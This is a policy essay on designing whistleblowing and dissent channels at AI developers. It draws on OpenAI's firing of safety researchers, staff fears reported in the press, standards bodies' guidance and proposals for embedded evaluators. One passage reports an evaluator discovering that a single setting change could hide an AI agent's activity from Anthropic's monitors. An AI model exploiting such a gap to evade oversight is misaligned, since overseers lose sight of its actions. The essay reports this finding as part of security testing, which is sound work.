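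OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, and it had itself invited METR in. The public does not know what the researchers shared, which rule this broke, or whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others. OpenAI could be telling the truth about the breach and still have punished the researchers more harshly because they were inconvenient. The researchers could also have wrongly believed that they were within the rules. If OpenAI published the rule and explained how it had enforced it before, that would help settle these questions without revealing what the researchers had shared.

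Aschenbrenner's dismissal had raised much the same problem two years earlier. He too said he had removed the sensitive parts of a document before showing it to outside researchers, but OpenAI considered it a leak. OpenAI might be using confidentiality as an excuse to remove critics, or the company and its safety researchers might never have agreed on how much they may tell outside experts, which would cause disputes even if everyone acted in good faith.

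If Wang's account is accurate and the email was a reason for her dismissal, she lost her job partly over a mistake that she had reported herself. The FAA waives penalties for many pilots who report inadvertent violations because it wants to hear about them. Employees who saw OpenAI do the opposite would have good reason not to report an email that they should not have been able to open.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on 8 October the researchers published a letter they had already sent to OpenAI's leadership. They addressed it to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They also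 urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The dismissals could have this chilling effect even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for them. Colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them. So far, the evidence for a chilling effect is the researchers' own word. They have recent contacts at OpenAI but also an interest in the outcome, and nobody has published a survey or a count of internal reports from before and after the dismissals.

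The dismissals became public at an awkward time for OpenAI. According to Koch and co-authors, Altman had said on 12 September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Later that month, the company's president signed an accord at the White House in which AI companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. News of the dismissals broke two days later. Koch and co-authors also accuse OpenAI of keeping at least one other incident involving its agents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that the company had not disclosed such incidents as quickly as it would have liked. These events help to explain why so many people doubted OpenAI's official reason for dismissing the researchers, though they do not show why it dismissed them.

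### When staff take their fears to reporters

In November 2026 Mills reported in Axios that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

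The companies' leaders already knew about the danger, so this does not prove that internal channels had failed. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. In the Potomac collision and the Boeing 757 cases, people with the power to act did not get the warnings or did not use them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff and executives were openly debating the risk, and executives would have learned little from a hotline.

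The sources feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and employees at more than one company thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If managers are softening warnings as they pass them up, as Argyris described, a direct route to the board could help. If executives have heard the full warning and disagree with it, another report will not change much, and staff need someone independent to judge the disagreement, as the nuclear regulator's panels try to do.

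The article cannot show how common these fears are. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be one in 400, and some of Mills's sources did not work at either company. People worried enough to talk to a reporter are likely to know others who feel the same, so "many employees" may be an overstatement. The article doesn't say whether the sources had first used an internal channel, so they can't be counted as 25 failed reports.

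In their replies, neither company disputed that staff were worried. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. Staff concerns may have contributed to these decisions, but so may accidents, competitors' disclosures and government pressure. Neither company has said how much each factor mattered.

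Talking to a reporter was also risky, since OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct. Some employees may have done it anyway because journalists protect their sources' names, while colleagues on a small team can often guess who made an internal complaint. OpenAI learns much less from a leak than from an internal report, because an investigator can ask an employee which test failed and look at the results, but nobody at the company can question an unnamed source in Axios. If the October dismissals made researchers more nervous about talking to evaluators, OpenAI may have lost some useful technical criticism without reducing the number of people who talk to the press.

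## How a channel can be designed so that the organisation learns

Companies can find plenty of advice on reporting channels, but researchers have tested very little of it. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper dedicated to whistleblower policy for AI, and it is more theoretical than their own. Anyone designing a channel for an AI developer therefore has to combine general guidance, untested proposals and lessons from other industries.

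The International Organization for Standardization's standard, *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), divides the work into receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. It defines wrongdoing as actions or omissions "that can cause harm", including future harm. This covers both the engineer's complaint that the company skipped a safety test and the complaint that the test was too weak anyway. The standard defines corrective action as removing the cause of a failure and preventing a recurrence, which goes further than running the missing test.

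Transparency International's *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022) sets out 20 principles for such systems. According to the legal news service PubKGroup, the group later published a self-assessment of over 130 questions so that organisations can compare their systems with best practice. This guidance draws mainly on professional experience and legal practice. Because it has to suit banks and charities as well as AI developers, AI developers have to look elsewhere for ways to settle technical disputes.

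### One form, two cases

An engineer who finds that a test was skipped often can't tell whether she is reporting misconduct or a safety concern, because she doesn't know whether somebody skipped it on purpose. Terracol recommends that the organisation let the reporter choose the channel and get her consent before passing her report to another department.

An AI developer could use a single form, from which the recipient opens two linked cases. The misconduct case would be used to establish whether somebody broke a rule, and the safety case whether the model is dangerous. Closing one would not close the other. OpenAI already treats the two kinds of report differently, but it formally investigates only misconduct.

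The evidence for this step comes from individual cases. At Microsoft, for example, a security team closed Shane Jones's report because it did not concern an intrusion. But the step requires almost no resources, so limited evidence is enough to justify trying it.

### Who receives the report

Terracol recommends that reports go to an officer who is free from conflicts of interest and answers directly to both the board and the head of the organisation. The company's lawyers are a poor choice for this role. The National Whistleblower Center, quoted by AIWI, warns that lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". They can advise the officer without running the channel.

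Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI has examined two other candidates. One is an ethics board, a group a company sets up to promote ethical behaviour. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that the board could take a whistleblower's concern to the directors. Because its members work for the company or under contract to it, an employee could tell them more than an outsider. But she would have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member would need relevant experience. Schuett and his co-authors call the idea very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse".

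Their own examples show that such a board may have little power. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. An employee who had reported a concern to that board would have been relying on people management felt free to ignore.

The other candidate is an internal audit team, which checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites studies that link such teams to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. As with busy hotlines, the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the team and that its value depends on the ability of its members.

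Internal audit is probably the better recipient because its staff work full time and already answer to the directors. They are unlikely to know whether a test can detect a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, so they should manage the case and let specialists judge the technical question. They should also check every case for conflicts of interest. At Google, the chair of the committee that handled Satrajit Chatterjee's criticism of a paper reported up to one of the paper's authors.

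### When everyone can guess who reported

None of this hides the identity of an engineer on a team of four, and an honest channel operator would tell her so before she submits anything. The company can then protect her from retaliation in ways that rely less on secrecy.

A company can make it harder for managers to tell whether somebody reported them by auditing some launches at random. If it audits four launches a year at random and one because of a report, a manager who learns of an audit can infer only a one in five chance that somebody reported him. This applies Chassang and Padró i Miquel's idea of weakening the link between reports and investigations. It works only if the two kinds of audit look the same to the manager.

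Another option is to have a surrogate argue the dissenter's case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led AI project, recommends offering dissenters a surrogate to preserve their anonymity. This would address a weakness of the US nuclear regulator's process, in which dissenters must argue under their own names. The surrogate would have to take technical questions back to the dissenter, which takes time, but the dissenter would not have to appear in person.

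Colleagues may also guess wrong about who reported, so Terracol recommends protecting anyone they suspect. A company could do this by requiring an executive from another department to approve any dismissal, demotion or transfer on the team for a year after a report. That would delay some justified decisions, and it would not stop colleagues from leaving the engineer out of conversations. The objection that anonymity fails in small teams is correct, but it is a reason to add other protections rather than abandon the channel.

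### Sorting reports without drowning in them

In triage, ISO's term for the first assessment of a report, the recipient judges the likelihood and severity of the harm, sets priorities and takes any preliminary measures. For an AI developer, the preliminary measures matter most, because a released model can do harm while a panel deliberates. The EU's deadlines are too long for such cases. Food and pharmaceutical companies acknowledge a report and take concrete measures within 24 hours, according to research that U4 cites. An AI developer could likewise give a senior person outside the launch team 24 hours to decide whether to restrict the model.

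Managers may fear that a welcoming channel will overwhelm reviewers with weak reports. The workload depends on how many reports get a full review. Suppose a developer receives 60 safety concerns a year, spends two hours reading each, and sends a quarter of them to panels of three specialists, who each spend 30 hours on a case. That takes 120 hours of reading and 1,350 hours of review, which together are less than one person's working year. Ten times as many concerns would take about eight people, and the company would have to become more selective about which ones get a full review, as Macrae argued hospitals should be.

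During selection, a busy reader, or one as sceptical as the Hamburg prosecutors, may reject good reports. A company could guard against this by giving a random fifth of the rejected reports to a second reader who doesn't know they were rejected. With 45 rejections a year, that would mean nine extra readings.

Outside advice can keep some weak concerns from reaching the channel. An engineer who first consults AIWI's anonymous Third Opinion service, whose independent experts she helps select, might learn that her worry rests on a misunderstanding, or that it is serious enough to report.

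### A panel that has to answer the question

The best model for the technical question is the nuclear regulator's panel of specialists who took no part in the original decision. An AI developer could form its panel from two specialists on other teams and one from outside the company.

The panel would have to work much faster than the regulator, which took more than a year over Michael Peck's objection. A deadline of 30 days seems reasonable for most questions, with a restriction on the model where the possible harm is severe. If the panel can't reach a conclusion by then, it should say what it still needs to find out.

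*Safety Features* argues that a dissent channel should be a way to resolve concerns, not just report them. The engineer should therefore get a written answer with reasons. U4 recommends telling reporters what the investigation found, which allegations it covered, and why it left out any others. For a disputed test, the panel should also say in its answer what evidence would change its mind, so that the engineer knows whether later results justify reopening the case.

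The whistleblower should see a draft, because she may know the test better than the panel does. Terracol calls whistleblowers "knowledgeable and interested stakeholders" who should have a chance to contribute to the follow-up.

No experiment has compared reasoned answers with brief ones. The best indirect evidence is a study by the British charity Protect, cited by U4, which found that employees may report a problem to their employer twice but rarely a third time if nothing happens. Some may have gone to a regulator and others given up, but either way their employer stopped hearing from them.

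If the engineer disagrees with the answer, she should be able to appeal to a committee of the board. Nowers and Terracol (2025), in *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, list several grounds for appeal, including the measures that the organisation took or failed to take. That ground matters because a company can agree with an engineer and still do nothing, as the managers in Widder and colleagues' study did.

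The evidence for appeals is weak. Peck lost his appeal, which doesn't show whether the process can correct a mistake. An appeal would achieve little if the directors relied on the executives whose decision they were reviewing, so the directors need their own technical adviser.

### Outsiders who work inside the company

The most recent proposal for AI developers would put independent evaluators in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving these evaluators access to systems, documents and staff similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. In a pilot in March 2026, an evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitors. Anthropic fixed another fault within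 24 hours of METR identifying it.

Embedded evaluators could also hear concerns that staff have not raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list this among the difficulties, but for a company that wants to learn it is an advantage, provided that the evaluators know what to do with such concerns.

One recommendation is that evaluators take findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. Evaluators should also be protected from retaliation by the developer and by their own employer. The developer's staff need the same protection, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that staff also need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator.

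Companies will object that outside reviewers endanger trade secrets, and an evaluator who studies a safeguard may indeed learn how to defeat it or how the company trained its model. *Embedded Assessments* suggests company-managed laptops, limits on taking copies away, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Terracol says that organisations should not exclude reports because they contain trade secrets, and that organisations with military or official secrets can set up special channels staffed by people entitled to see them.

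Secrecy also increases the need for a good channel. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing deserves more attention in AI partly because trade secrecy can stop outsiders from examining a system.

### Asking why without asking who

Once the company knows that a launch manager waived the test, it can discipline him, but it also needs to find out why he had the power to waive it and why he wanted to. These tasks conflict, because he will be less frank about the pressure on him if his answers could get him fired. Tamuz observed the same conflict in aviation.

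The company should therefore separate the review of causes from the misconduct investigation. The reviewers would leave names out of their report and keep what people told them confidential, except for evidence of a crime or a deliberate cover-up. NASA's aviation reporting system, which has similar rules, is fairly good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under them. However, pilots have much less reason to defend a commercial decision than a manager in charge of a product launch.

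Nowers and Terracol recommend counting the cases in which an organisation corrected a weakness in its policies or controls "whether or not the investigation revealed wrongdoing". The review of causes should not depend on a finding of wrongdoing either. If the launch manager had permission to waive the test, he did nothing wrong, and the problem is the permission. The directors should commission the review, because it may conclude that they set an unrealistic launch date.

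A general counsel might warn that a candid review could become evidence in a lawsuit. *Embedded Assessments* notes that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to legal demands once a company shares them with evaluators. The company can reduce this risk by keeping its lawyers' advice in a separate document, since US law generally protects confidential legal advice but not the facts behind it. The logs and emails that prove the test was missing could be used in court even if the company writes no review. A company that writes nothing down will also struggle to show that it took the warning seriously.

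Explaining a failure in writing still carries some legal risk, because a clear explanation is more useful to an opposing lawyer than raw logs. Legislators could reduce this risk by making such analyses confidential. A 2005 US law generally does this for analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations, but it doesn't protect ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI developers should keep original records available to courts and regulators so that companies can't use it to hide evidence.

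### Looking across reports

Each missing test may have an innocent explanation. One team's server crashed, another had a new employee, and a third ran out of time. Only someone who reads all three reports can see that every team had scheduled the test for the last two days before launch.

U4 describes a "back office" that records concerns and uses the data to improve how an organisation manages risk. For an AI developer, each record should include which safeguard failed, at what stage of the launch, and what took priority over it. Analysts don't need to know who made each report. Their analysis should include reports that investigators couldn't confirm, because Nowers and Terracol point out that even incomplete information can help strengthen controls.

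A named executive should have to respond to each pattern the analysts identify, so that a warning like the one about Boeing 757s reaches somebody who can act on it. With only a handful of reports a year, some patterns will be coincidences, so the executive should be free to reject a pattern if they give reasons.

### Checking the repair

A company can't conclude that a repair worked just because the problem hasn't returned. If teams used to skip the test in one launch out of ten, there would be a 35 percent chance that the next ten launches all included it even if nothing had changed (0.9^10). The chance of such a run falls below 5 percent only when it reaches 29 launches.

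A direct check is much quicker. An auditor can try to release a dummy model without a test result and see whether the launch system stops it. The auditor should repeat the attempt six months later, because somebody may have added an exception. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence for evaluators, partly so that evaluators can test whether repairs still work as a developer's systems change.

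### Telling staff and the public

Nowers and Terracol recommend an annual public report with case examples in a "you said, we did" format. The report can give small numbers as ranges, such as "1–3", and leave out identifying details to avoid exposing anyone. They argue that such reports help overcome the fear that speaking up is futile, which they call the main reason people don't do it.

The Hamburg game supports this argument less, because fear mattered more than futility in it. Publication should help staff who doubt that anyone will act, but it can't replace protection.

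Trade secrets are a weaker objection here, because a company can reveal that it changed who may waive a test without explaining how the test works. AIWI makes the same point about whistleblowing policies, which describe procedures, not technology. For reports that do contain sensitive details, *Embedded Assessments* describes a sensible limit on redaction, which Anthropic's chief executive proposed for evaluators' reports. The developer could remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators could state whether the removals affect their conclusions.

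### One report through two channels

Suppose the engineer reports both her complaints the day after a launch. The minimal channel consists of an anonymous form, a compliance officer and a ban on retaliation.

| | Minimal channel | Channel built for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Compliance acknowledges the report and opens one case | Internal audit opens two linked cases; an executive outside the launch team limits access to the model |
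| Day 5 | The team runs the missing test and the model passes | The same |
| Day 10 | Compliance closes the case and tells her it has taken appropriate action | The misconduct case finds that the launch manager had permission to waive the test |
| Day 30 | Nothing further happens | A panel agrees in writing that the test misses one kind of attack, but rejects her proposed replacement |
| Day 60 | The board reads that the company closed one process-related case | The review of causes finds that launch managers can waive tests to meet their own deadlines; the directors transfer that power to someone with no stake in the date |
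| Day 240 | Another manager waives the test before a rushed launch | An auditor tries to launch a dummy model without the test, and the system blocks it |

With the minimal channel, the company stops learning on day 5, when the model passes the test. Everyone then has a reason to regard the matter as settled, although the company found out only after the launch that the model was safe to release, at least by the standard of a weak test. Nobody behaved badly, and the channel worked in four of the five senses: the engineer used it, her report was accurate, the company ran the test and she kept her job. But the company did not learn from the report, because the next launch manager has the same power and the same deadline.

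The better channel can also fail. The panel might wrongly approve the test, or the directors might let launch managers keep their power to waive it because a competitor is about to release a model. But in either case, someone with authority would have had to decide and write down the reasons, and the engineer or a later evaluator could challenge those reasons.

### Measures that are hard to game

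Once managers know how directors will judge a channel, they can improve the figures without improving the channel. The measure and the way the company calculates it both affect how easy this is.

| Measure | How to make it look good | A version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Send quick, empty replies; leave hard cases open | Count only reasoned answers, and include the age of open cases |
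| Share of reports that lead to a process change | Make trivial changes | Count changes that an auditor finds still working six months later |
| Repeat problems | Give the same fault a new name, or stop looking for it | Have auditors search launches for faults the company says it fixed |
| Reporters' careers a year later | Count only dismissals | Compare pay, promotions, projects and departures with those of similar colleagues |
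| Staff trust | Survey only people who have just had training | Have an outside body survey a random sample, and publish the response rate |

Leaving out open cases can greatly lower the average time to answer. If a company closes eight cases in 10 days each and leaves two open for 300 days, the average for closed cases is still 10 days, and the two open cases may be the ones that threaten a launch.

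A company shouldn't aim for 100 percent of reports to lead to a change, since some reports are mistaken and some faults need only a simple repair. But if the share stays near zero for years, the company is either receiving very unusual reports or not learning from them.

A company needs to follow reporters' careers for a long time because a poor performance review or a missed promotion may come months after the report. OpenAI may check for retaliation after 30 to 45 days, which would miss most of these. Nowers and Terracol suggest asking people who complained of retaliation about their experience when the case closes and again after six months or a year. The number of reporters will be small, so a high departure rate could be due to chance. If 10 percent of employees normally leave within a year, there is about a 13 percent chance that at least 4 of 20 reporters would leave without any retaliation.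 A company would therefore need to combine several years of data, and it could not follow people who stayed anonymous.

To measure trust, a company could survey people who have used the channel and ask, as Nowers and Terracol propose, whether they would recommend it to a colleague. They also treat a falling share of anonymous reports as a possible sign of growing trust, but the share can also fall because frightened employees have stopped reporting. For example, if a company receives 20 anonymous and 20 named reports one year, and 15 fewer anonymous reports but the same number of named ones the next, the anonymous share falls from 50 to 20 percent.

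The number of reports should never be a target, because managers could lower it by discouraging people from reporting or raise it by asking their teams to report trivial problems.

A more useful figure is the share of audit-detected problems that staff had already reported. Suppose random audits find 20 skipped steps in a year and staff had reported 6 of them, or 30 percent. If the number of reports then halves but the share stays at 30 percent, the company probably has fewer problems. If the share falls to 5 percent, staff have probably stopped speaking up. This measure works only for faults an auditor can recognise, such as a missing test, so the company would still need its engineers to report when a test is too weak.
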